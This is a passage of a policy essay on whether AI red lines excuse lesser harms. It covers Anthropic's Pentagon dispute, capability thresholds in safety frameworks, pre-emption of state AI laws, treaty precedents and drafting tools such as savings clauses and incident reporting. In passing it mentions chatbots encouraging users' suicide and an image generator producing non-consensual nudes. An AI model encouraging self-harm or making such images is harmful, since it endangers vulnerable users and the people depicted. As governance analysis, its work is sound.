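Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly described what it would allow outside its red lines. It did so during a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Fortune (2026) reported that after talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved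 for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that she called the government's action retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

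In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current AI systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

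Amodei was just as clear about what Anthropic supported. He endorsed using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". He thought even fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical, and Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. In a CBS interview, transcribed in *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, he said Anthropic was okay with "98 or 99%" of what the department wanted to do.

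Critics pointed to serious harms in that 98 or 99%. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control discussed two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly use AI to generate huge lists of targets. A human makes the final decision, so such a system falls outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. But people may come to rely on the AI to choose whom to kill, and Asaro asked how carefully anyone checks the lists.

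This worry became more concrete after the US attack on Iran. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the attack on 28 February, less than a day after Trump's ban. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* says the military was widely reported to have used Claude to select targets in the war. It also notes that a limit on domestic surveillance may fall short of human rights standards, which also protect foreigners.

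Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, defended Anthropic's right to set limits and credited it with trying, which he thought was more than its competitors had done. But he suspected that the limit on weapons had no practical effect, because the military has no fully autonomous weapons that it wants Claude to power. If so, the red line covers a hypothetical weapon while AI-made target lists are already in use. He also found "mass surveillance" too vague, since it could include cameras outside the Pentagon. He suggested restricting the term to covert bulk data collection, which would allow Claude to analyse data that the government had already obtained. This definition would clarify both what the limit covers and what falls outside it.

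The limits probably didn't make Anthropic view target lists or foreign surveillance more favourably. Amodei supports military uses because he thinks democracies must defend themselves against autocracies such as China and Russia, and he could believe that without having any red lines. To that extent, his statement describes a tolerance the company already had.

The limits may still have made the other uses possible. Anthropic was prepared to lose its contract rather than give up the two safeguards, so it would supply Claude for everything else only if they stayed. Someone who opposes AI-made target lists could fairly complain that the red lines allowed a company with a reputation for caution to help produce those lists. But the effect on the war may have been small, because the department had other suppliers. By the time of the dispute, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards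 for the department's unclassified systems.

Fixed limits may also discourage a supplier from asking questions about anything else. In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir, the defence contractor that provided the access, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The question alarmed the Pentagon, and Anthropic denied that it had meant to signal disapproval. A senior official complained that negotiating over individual uses was unworkable. In a statement the following month, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A customer like this wants a short list of exceptions and no arguments about the rest, and publishing such a list makes it harder for a company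 to object later to a use it did not foresee. Still, the Pentagon also resisted Anthropic's two limits, so it would hardly have welcomed case-by-case objections from a company without fixed limits.

*Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, in Tech Policy Press, makes a separate complaint that private companies shouldn't be setting these limits at all. It calls the practice "reverse regulation".

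### Below a capability threshold

The big AI developers also have frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that the companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill at, say, helping people make biological weapons, the company must add safeguards before it goes ahead. Below that level, the framework doesn't require the extra safeguards, although other company rules may.

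Frameworks like these concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. A chatbot doesn't need any unusual ability to encourage a suicide. The one in the earlier example behaved badly but was no more persuasive than an ordinary person, so testers could measure its capabilities perfectly and find nothing to trigger a safeguard.

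Companies handle self-harm under different rules. Meta, for example, lists "Suicide and Self-Injury" among its content policies, along with fraud, bullying and spam. Outside the companies, ordinary law deals with self-harm, as in the suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe. So leaving self-harm out of a framework for catastrophes doesn't show that a company tolerates it.

The framework could still do harm by taking up staff time. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 days for testing before a release. Without a framework, it might spend 40 days testing how the model talks to people in crisis. If the framework requires 80 days of tests for weapons and cyberattacks, at most 20 remain. That would be a permissive effect, even if everyone at the company cared about suicide as much as before. But the company might also respond to the framework by paying for another 80 days of testing,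 leaving the original 40 untouched. A researcher would need the company's budgets and schedules to find out which happened.

Some proposals would explicitly lower the requirements. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI safety should improve at the same rate as AI capability, so that plotting one against the other would give a line at 45 degrees. Red lines cover cases where capability is so far ahead of safety that a catastrophe becomes possible. To warn developers before they get there, Yang and colleagues propose a "yellow line". Models above it would need rigorous safeguards, but those below it "would require only basic testing and evaluation".

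A yellow line would start precautions well before the catastrophe, but it doesn't answer the permission objection, because it only adds an earlier threshold on the same scale. The red lines that Yang and colleagues have in mind concern autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A cheap companion chatbot could be very bad at nearly all of these and still be dangerous to a lonely teenager. If regulators adopted the proposal, the chatbot's maker could cite the rule as a reason to do only basic tests.

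A good argument for the proposal is that testing experts are scarce and should spend their time on the most capable models. The harm a yellow line would do depends largely on what basic testing includes. If every chatbot had to pass a test on conversations about suicide, however limited its other abilities, the line would do little harm to people in crisis. If basic testing meant a few checks for weapons and hacking, the line would itself cause neglect, because developers would take the rule as permission to do less.

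### Thresholds that inform a decision

A threshold becomes a permission when a company uses it to decide when to go ahead as well as when to stop. A red line only forbids the company to release a model whose estimated risk reaches the limit. The company may add its own rule that any model below the limit can be released. The red line doesn't entail that rule, just as a red line at a thousand deaths doesn't permit causing fewer, but the rule is convenient for a manager who has to decide on a deadline.

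Koessler and colleagues argue against using thresholds in this way. They recommend that companies define how much risk would be too much (a risk threshold), use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The risk threshold should inform the decision at each stage but never be "the sole basis for a strict decision-rule".

Koessler and colleagues' main reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Suppose a company will accept a one in 10,000 chance of some disaster and estimates the chance at one in 20,000. The model passes, but if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the real chance is one in 2,000, five times the limit. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The incentive is strongest where a low number is enough to win approval.

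However, managers who may treat a limit as one consideration among several can find a reason to cross it. One argument for risk thresholds is that choosing a limit in advance prevents this kind of motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A company can answer the permission objection without giving managers that much discretion. It could treat any breach of the limit as final and still require more than staying within the limit for approval.

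British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. The risk is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year, and "broadly acceptable" only below one in a million. An operator whose plant poses a risk of one in 100,000 a year is well below the first limit but can't claim that the regulator considers the risk broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies necessarily accept some risk when they release a model, whether or not they have a threshold. By releasing one, a company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody will acquire a biological weapon. When it writes down a limit, it makes public a tolerance that it would otherwise have kept to itself or never examined. The number may shock people even though it didn't create the risk.

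### Thresholds that move

Critics worry that companies move their thresholds as models get close to them. A company can do this without changing the threshold's wording, by changing how it decides whether a model has reached it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of the company's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model already could. Anthropic then contacted those five, who had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or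 became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold within three months.

The five who said yes may well have been mistaken, since some of their other answers were hard to reconcile with a yes. But going back to them alone could only lower the count, and critics objected that Anthropic hadn't questioned the other eleven in the same way. They could make that criticism because Anthropic had published the details. The company also expected such judgements to become much more ambiguous with later models.

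Beyond Work's *When Harm Is a Feature*, a newsletter essay about Meta's standards, cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan described how NASA engineers grew used to technical risks through small compromises that became routine. Her account doesn't fit Meta very well, because staff there approved the chatbot rules openly and in writing, but it fits moving thresholds better. Each release goes slightly further than the last, nothing terrible happens, and the next step looks normal. But on this account people grow comfortable because there has been no disaster, and they could grow comfortable just as easily at a company with no thresholds.

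Some critics of red lines suggest that the lines themselves could make people more tolerant of harm. If developers keep crossing lines without consequences, the public may stop reacting, and even a chemical attack carried out with AI's help might seem like one more broken line. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it. It differs from the effect that worried Haimes because it would come from failing to enforce a line and would weaken people's reaction to harms above it.

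Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that they avoid locking in safety measures too early, and Meta's revision made its rules on children stricter. But if a company raises a threshold the week after a model reaches it, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the company had already decided to release the model.

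## The reply that having no line forbids nothing

When Haimes suggested in the Into AI Safety interview that a red line might excuse the harms below it, Cizem replied that without a line, people have nothing to point to and each incident is "permissible in some way".

### The argument and its hidden premise

Written out, the baseline reply is short.

1. Without a red line, every AI incident is permissible.
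2. A red line forbids some incidents.
3. So a red line can't make more incidents permissible than there would be without it.

Premise 1 is much stronger than the argument needs. Let $F_0$ be the set of acts that rules forbid before anyone adopts a red line, and let $R$ be the set that the red line forbids. If the old rules stay in force, the acts forbidden afterwards are

$$F_1 = F_0 \cup R$$

Everything in $F_0$ is also in $F_1$, so nothing that was forbidden becomes permitted. This is true whether $F_0$ is empty, as Cizem's wording implies, or contains the whole of criminal law.

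The argument does depend on something Cizem left unstated, which is that the old rules survive. Suppose that adopting the red line ends some of them, and let $D$ be the set of acts that only those rules forbade. Then

$$F_1 = (F_0 \setminus D) \cup R$$

Any act in $D$ but not in $R$ is newly permitted. If there is such an act, the red line has legitimised it, as the objection claims, even if nobody's attitudes have changed.

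The baseline reply also concerns only rules. In the experiment by Danz and colleagues, consumers cared less about fair wages once there was a minimum wage, although it gave firms no new freedom. So the reply can defeat the legal version of the objection, but not the versions about attitudes or company behaviour.

### What existing law already forbids

Premise 1 is false for most incidents where somebody is badly hurt. The families and states suing OpenAI rely on ordinary law about negligence, defective products and misleading claims. Many countries also have product-safety authorities that can order a dangerous product off the market. These laws don't require a minimum number of victims.

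A gap in one country's law may not exist in another's. OpenAI has argued in California that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. That argument would be harder to make under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which treats software as a product even if people use it over the internet. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm.

Global Partners Digital goes further and argues that red lines create no new obligations. It says international human rights law already binds states and companies, and requires governments to restrict practices that nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Red lines would apply that law to AI. If the group is right, mass surveillance was never permissible.

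Someone who supports red lines can give up premise 1 with little loss. The more existing law forbids, the less a red line could permit by leaving something out.

Cizem may have meant something weaker than legal permission. She also said that even one case of AI causing self-harm or suicide "should be like a red line", but that such cases keep happening and people may start paying attention only when the cases reach a certain percentage. On this reading, an incident is permissible if it happens and nobody does anything about it. That can be true even where the law is good if, for instance, a bereaved family doesn't know that a chatbot was involved or can't afford a lawsuit.

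Existing rules can also miss an AI incident because lawmakers wrote them for something else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that several countries rely on older systems for reporting fraud, cyberattacks or breaches of privacy. If a model fails without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it, however serious the consequences. South Korea has a general AI statute, but at the end of July 2026 the country's only provision on reporting serious AI incidents was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A company outside finance, such as the maker of a companion chatbot, might not know whom to tell.

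### Where national prohibitions are missing

Premise 1 is closer to true for catastrophic risks. The middle-power study counted 127 prohibitions aimed at general-purpose AI, of which 90 restrict what people do with it, 24 restrict what it can do and 13 forbid a particular result. Only one of the 127 concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. None specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Nigeria has no such prohibition, and South Africa has no rule on general-purpose AI in any of the four areas the researchers searched: prohibitions, risk assessment, testing and incident reporting.

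These counts leave out ordinary law and everything to do with defence and national security. South Africa has no rule about AI that helps people make biological weapons, but that doesn't mean it permits the weapons. Such countries lack a rule that applies earlier, when a developer is about to release a model that could help. By the time the police can charge someone with making a weapon, the model may have been available for a year.

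Most existing prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice, including all but one of those in the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. According to the study, this is because legislatures ban most readily where they can extend an existing law, such as a criminal code or an online safety law. They seldom have a comparable law for weapons or loss of control.

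Countries have done more about harms that can reach one person at a time than about those that could kill thousands, which is nearly the reverse of what Haimes feared. A red line against catastrophe would therefore address the harms that the law covers less. But existing laws on individual harms may still not cover a chatbot that encourages suicide. Britain's binding provisions, for instance, are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model.

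Many bans would also do little to stop incidents from being permissible in Cizem's practical sense. Of the 39 absolute bans in the study, 27 specify no way of detecting a breach. More than half of all 127 prohibitions don't specify who would detect one, and most of the rest rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself. Conditional bans more often provide for detection, because they tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. A country could therefore be less likely to catch violators under an absolute ban than under a conditional one.

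### When a new rule displaces a stricter one

The baseline reply fails if a red line displaces stricter rules. The United States has spent a year arguing over whether federal AI policy should displace stricter state rules. Under pre-emption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Suppose one state forbids chatbots to encourage suicide in anyone, and its neighbour has no such rule. Congress then forbids it only when the user is a child. Children in the second state gain protection either way. If the federal law allows stricter state laws, adults in the first state keep the protection they had. If it overrides those laws, they lose it, and a new ban has made something permissible that used to be forbidden.

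Existing state laws could be lost. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The Trump administration first tried to restrain the states without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also allows states to lose some federal broadband money if their AI laws count as "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on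 a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly pre-empts conflicting laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested each step, arguing that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way.

Members of Congress have meanwhile moved from a federal ceiling on state AI laws towards a federal floor. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that this applied to laws on AI development.

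The two also sponsored a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would be a ceiling on some subjects and leave others alone. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have legislated on much the same subjects. But the bill's savings clauses would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. A state could still protect children from chatbots, and a family could still sue for negligence, but the state couldn't create a new duty for developers to report suicides linked to their models.

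On 19 November, Trahan published a revised version that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that none of them would pre-empt stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

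None of the three is law, and few AI bills get far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects for a legal minimum standard there.

Even a federal floor can displace a useful state law, because somebody has to decide which of the two is stricter. Suppose a state requires developers to send a brief report of any death within a day, and a federal law requires a full investigation within a month. Each protects people in a way the other doesn't. If a court decided that the federal law was more protective, the state would lose its early warning.

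The federal bills mostly concern evaluation and disclosure, so they aren't international red lines, but an international red line could lead to the same dispute. A treaty that obliges governments to forbid one thing doesn't normally stop them from forbidding more. However, when a national legislature turns the treaty into domestic law, companies that would prefer one rule to fifty could lobby to make the agreed line the only one. If they succeeded, Cizem's reply would fail, because people in the stricter states would have been better off without the red line.

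### The floor reply

Cizem also rejected the idea that a red line permits everything below it. "Everything before that isn't permissible", she told Into AI Safety. She compared red lines to the top tier of the EU's AI Act, which sorts risks by severity and attaches different duties to different tiers. She thought everyone should already be monitoring a system and responding when it is only high-risk. On this view, when a system crosses a red line, the earlier precautions have already failed.

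*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives one reason to ban the worst harms and only manage the rest: different harms need different tools. The essay accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties may address some harms. But it argues that they can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control, so developers must prove in advance that their systems won't behave that way. Similarly, a country doesn't tolerate fraud just because it prosecutes fraud after the event while requiring a licence before a nuclear plant can open.

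The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines give the political answer that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, which is why they call red lines the lowest common denominator. If so, the threshold is set where governments' interests begin to overlap, without implying that deaths below it don't matter.

Global Partners Digital uses a similar phrase, "minimum common denominator for accountability", for a different list. It wants to ban biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. The group believes human rights forbid these practices, but some governments use them and would be reluctant to stop. A minimum based on human rights can therefore be much stricter than one based on what governments will accept. The group points to broad agreement on its list, and all 193 members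 of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a government could support it without giving up much.

The difference affects what a treaty would cover. The middle-power study sorted national prohibitions by the six subjects raised at the Global Call's workshops, and nine of the twelve prohibitions on surveillance didn't fit under any of them. Eight of those nine are in the EU's AI Act, including the bans on scraping facial images and on live facial recognition. The campaign does list mass surveillance among its examples of possible red lines, but negotiators who kept to the six subjects would leave out the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study. Europeans would keep their protection, because a treaty wouldn't repeal the AI Act, but people living under a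 government that wants to use these systems would gain no protection from them.

The floor reply also depends on somebody managing the harms below the line, and the record on that is poor. Only 22% of the provisions in the middle-power study are in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision in the four areas searched. Six of the 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them are binding. Ten jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany.

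Harms that accumulate one case at a time are especially likely to be missed. The study cites Gomez and colleagues, who compared California's law with the AI Act and found that neither has a mechanism for adding together related incidents that are individually too small to count. In the twenty jurisdictions, every reporting duty covers only what one company or authority controls. If users of five different chatbots died in similar circumstances, no authority would be responsible for connecting the cases.

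A red line can itself include some of this management. The Global Call's example on children's safety forbids hidden or manipulative interactions with minors, and also calls for an assessment of the effects on children's rights before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. The stated reason is that harms to children are cumulative and may not be visible at first. None of the Global Call's other examples includes monitoring after release, so for adults the floor reply depends on other laws that many countries haven't passed.

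### Whether the minimum absorbs attention

A floor leaves room for stricter rules, but governments may never write them. Diplomats, ministers and the campaigners who lobby them have limited time. A minister who has just signed a treaty against AI catastrophes can tell voters that the government has dealt with AI, and colleagues may be happy to move on to other issues. Even a perfectly drafted floor could then leave people worse off than if the government had spent that time on everyday harms.

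Experience at the AI summits suggests that one topic can displace another. In the Into AI Safety interview, Cizem recalled that broadening the Paris summit seemed to push safety aside, and said that the host country largely decides what each summit is about. If discussion of adoption could displace discussion of catastrophic risk, a focus on catastrophic risk could presumably displace discussion of ordinary harm. She also said that countries without their own advanced models have different concerns, including what mass adoption will do to their societies and whether they will have a say in decisions. Their governments could reasonably see a treaty on loss of control as somebody else's priority.

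The middle-power study gives a more specific reason to worry. According to the study, international debate has concentrated on what to prohibit, while the more immediate question for middle powers may be what they can verify. Eleven of them have a body that evaluates AI systems, counting the European AI Office, but only that office has the power to act on what it finds. Governments could give the others such powers without waiting for a treaty. If officials postpone that work until negotiators have agreed on red lines, the negotiations will have done some harm by delaying it, whatever the final text contains.

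Some evidence also counts against the rejoinder. At the summit in India, The Future Society, which helps to run the red-lines campaign, held one session on red lines and another on reporting AI incidents across borders. Cizem sees today's incidents as signs that AI is approaching a threshold, so her campaign has its own reason to want small harms recorded. But that reason doesn't extend to every small harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may not be a sign of any coming catastrophe, and people watching for catastrophe could lose interest in it.

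People who don't negotiate treaties do much of the work on lesser harms. In the fourteen months after the Global Call's launch, the lawsuits against OpenAI multiplied, and Britain passed its Crime and Policing Act. It is hard to see how the campaign could have slowed any of this, since a state attorney general doesn't need a diplomat's help to file a complaint. The competition for attention is likely to be most serious inside foreign ministries, at summits and in small governments where the same few officials handle everything to do with AI.

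### Whether a first line makes later ones easier

Supporters of red lines expect the opposite of displacement. The OECD essay argues that red lines would lay the groundwork for wider cooperation, including common standards and incident-reporting systems. If so, a later line may cover a harm that falls below the first.

The Montreal Protocol, which the Global Call cites as a precedent, supports this view. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. It required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and aerosols, and to freeze consumption of three related gases used in fire extinguishers. The parties later tightened these limits, though an objector could have complained that the treaty legitimised the half it still allowed. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they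 brought the date forward to 1996 and added more chemicals.

The protocol made this easier. Expert panels reassess the science at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without asking every country to ratify the change. Stronger evidence after 1987 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer also helped, as did the substitutes that manufacturers developed. Governments might have tightened their rules for those reasons even without a first treaty, but they would have had to set up a process for doing so together.

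The substitutes for CFCs are awkward for supporters of red lines. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol forbade CFCs but didn't restrict HFCs, so it helped create a market for HFCs. The parties didn't agree to cut HFCs until 2016, nearly thirty years after the original treaty. Businesses had moved to what was still allowed, and nobody had to think that warming the climate was acceptable. A red line against AI systems that manipulate whole populations could likewise encourage developers to build systems that manipulate customers one at a time.

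Some first lines don't lead to much. The Biological Weapons Convention, also on the Global Call's list of precedents, came into force in 1975 and still has no body to verify that countries comply. Negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001.

Lawmakers have had only a few years to build on their first AI rules, and the results are mixed. The middle-power study reports that the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, issued prohibitions on AI in 2023 and added a certification system in 2026 to check compliance with them. In the EU, a code of practice followed the AI Act in 2025. It addresses catastrophic risks in more detail and includes an obligation not to proceed where the risk of losing control is too great. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU has since removed the European Commission's power to give such codes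 general validity.

In the United States, California passed the first state law aimed at developers of frontier models in 2025, and New York and Illinois now have laws of their own. Colorado, by contrast, rewrote its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Although supporters of regulation could have extended Colorado's first law, having a law in place also gave opponents something to attack.

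## How red lines can be drafted so that lesser harms stay covered

Drafters can use the text of a red line to address the harms it leaves out, though they can't control whether later governments build on it. Recent laws on chatbots and AI-generated images use several drafting techniques to do this.

### Savings clauses

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* contains a typical savings clause. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It makes operators' duties "cumulative" to those under other law, and states that it must not be read as relieving them of any of those other duties. A family could therefore sue for negligence even if the company had complied fully with SB 243.

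The EU's AI Act has a similar clause, Article 5(8), which keeps prohibitions in other EU law in force. In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The explanatory paragraphs of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* state that prosecutors can still bring charges under criminal law and that victims keep their national remedies.

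Savings clauses answer the legal form of the objection, because they stop a new ban from displacing old ones. But they don't help where no existing law covers a harm. A savings clause in a treaty also may not stop a national legislature from overriding stricter local rules when it implements the treaty. An international red line would need a stronger clause that forbids governments from using the treaty to justify lowering existing protection.

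The main drawback of savings clauses is that two authorities may want to punish the same conduct, so the EU regulation refers member states to the rule against punishing someone twice for one offence. The clauses are also unlikely to affect public attitudes, since few parents will read a provision like California's, which is in the last section of its chapter.

### Graded duties below the prohibition

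Drafters can also attach lighter duties to harms that don't justify a ban. Lowering the red line to cover those harms would often be a mistake. In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors say that red lines should be reserved for things that would cause severe harm and are obviously unacceptable. A chatbot that keeps a teenager up until two in the morning wouldn't meet that test, but someone should still be required to address the problem.

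SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A later bill would add duties to protect children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the June 2026 version, which would require operators to assess and reduce risks, submit to annual independent audits and, by default, limit a child to two hours a day. If a child's account is linked to a parent's and shows a substantial risk of harm, the operator would have to notify the parent within 12 hours. The harms the bill covers include foreseeable physical or financial harm, with no minimum number of victims.

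These duties answer the objection that companies will use red lines as an excuse. A manager can't release a product merely because it crosses no red line if the law also requires a risk assessment and a crisis protocol.

California's experience also shows that banning the worst conduct can be harder than imposing lighter duties. In 2025 its legislature passed AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said he wanted to build instead on SB 243, whose lighter duties became law.

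Lighter duties still cost money. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements in SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would fall disproportionately on startups. Companies can also read a duty as permission to do nothing more. For example, if the law requires a chatbot to display a hotline number, a company may treat that as its only obligation.

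The EU built some grading into its ban on intimate images. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes the material and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. One isolated image therefore doesn't make a system illegal. Under a similar rule, a regulator who found a chatbot sending 1,200 encouraging replies a week could judge the safeguards instead of having to withdraw every chatbot that ever failed. However, the EU accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, so someone still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient. A victim of the remaining failures could ask Haimes's question again.

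### Lists that don't claim to be complete

A treaty can state that leaving a practice off its list is not evidence that anyone accepts it. This answers the legal argument that drafters who listed some practices must have meant to permit the others. The statement would also be true, because nobody can list in advance every unacceptable thing that a general-purpose system might do.

If a list of red lines is described as "non-exhaustive", a regulator could take that as authority to punish practices that aren't on it. That would conflict with the principle that there is no crime without a law, and developers would have to guess what else was forbidden. It is safer for drafters to say that the list is complete for the purpose of punishment, but that nobody may infer approval from an omission.

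The EU regulation takes a riskier approach by describing at length what its ban on intimate images leaves out, such as cartoonish depictions and changes to the background of an existing intimate picture. These exclusions help artists and software companies know what the ban covers, but a company could quote them as if they were approvals. They give only weak permission, meaning that this ban doesn't cover these things. A cartoon that humiliates a recognisable colleague might still break another law.

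Stating that a list is incomplete takes almost no effort, but the statement can influence only people who read it. It would also do little to help a contractor, like those who applied Meta's standards, decide whether to accept a particular reply.

### Scheduled review

The AI Act requires the European Commission to review its list of prohibited practices every year. The list adopted in 2024 did not include systems that generate sexual images of real people. In 2026, non-consensual nude images produced by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused global outrage, and on 7 May EU negotiators agreed on a ban. "Today the EU has drawn a red line," said Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

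Scheduled reviews address the worry that the first list will permanently determine which harms matter. The EU regulation cites the duty to keep the list under review and the spread of these systems. The scandal probably mattered more than the review schedule, but a scheduled review also gives officials an occasion to consider harms that never cause a scandal.

A review can also weaken protection. In the same deal, the negotiators delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, the tier just below the prohibitions. Someone who shares Haimes's concern could fairly point out that the EU drew a new red line while postponing the rules beneath it. The ban probably didn't cause the delay, since, according to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. But drafters could guard against such trades by requiring a larger majority to weaken a rule than to add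 one.

### Incident and near-miss reporting

Reviewers need evidence of what has gone wrong. At the Athens Roundtable, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to collect it in a session separate from the one on red lines. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records that AI incidents now come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

Reports of a serious incident show that a risk is real, which strengthens the case for an existing red line. Reports of a series of near misses can show that AI systems are approaching a line. Reports can also reveal a harm that nobody had considered, which may need a new line. Reporting therefore answers the claim that red lines reduce the pressure to prevent lesser harms, provided that those harms are reportable and somebody has to read the reports.

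The participants disagreed about what an incident is. Some definitions require damage, while others include near misses and hazards. Some cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as a bully using AI to write messages that urge a classmate to kill herself. The participants also disagreed about whether an incident must be a discrete event. Their example was rapid job losses from automation, which some regarded as the technology working normally and others as a harm that companies should report.

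The Future Society compares four existing definitions. SB 53 is California's law on frontier models, and the AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports. The table applies each definition to cases involving a chatbot.

| Definition | A user dies by suicide after encouraging replies | The chatbot encourages suicide but the user is unharmed | Many users lose sleep and see less of their friends |
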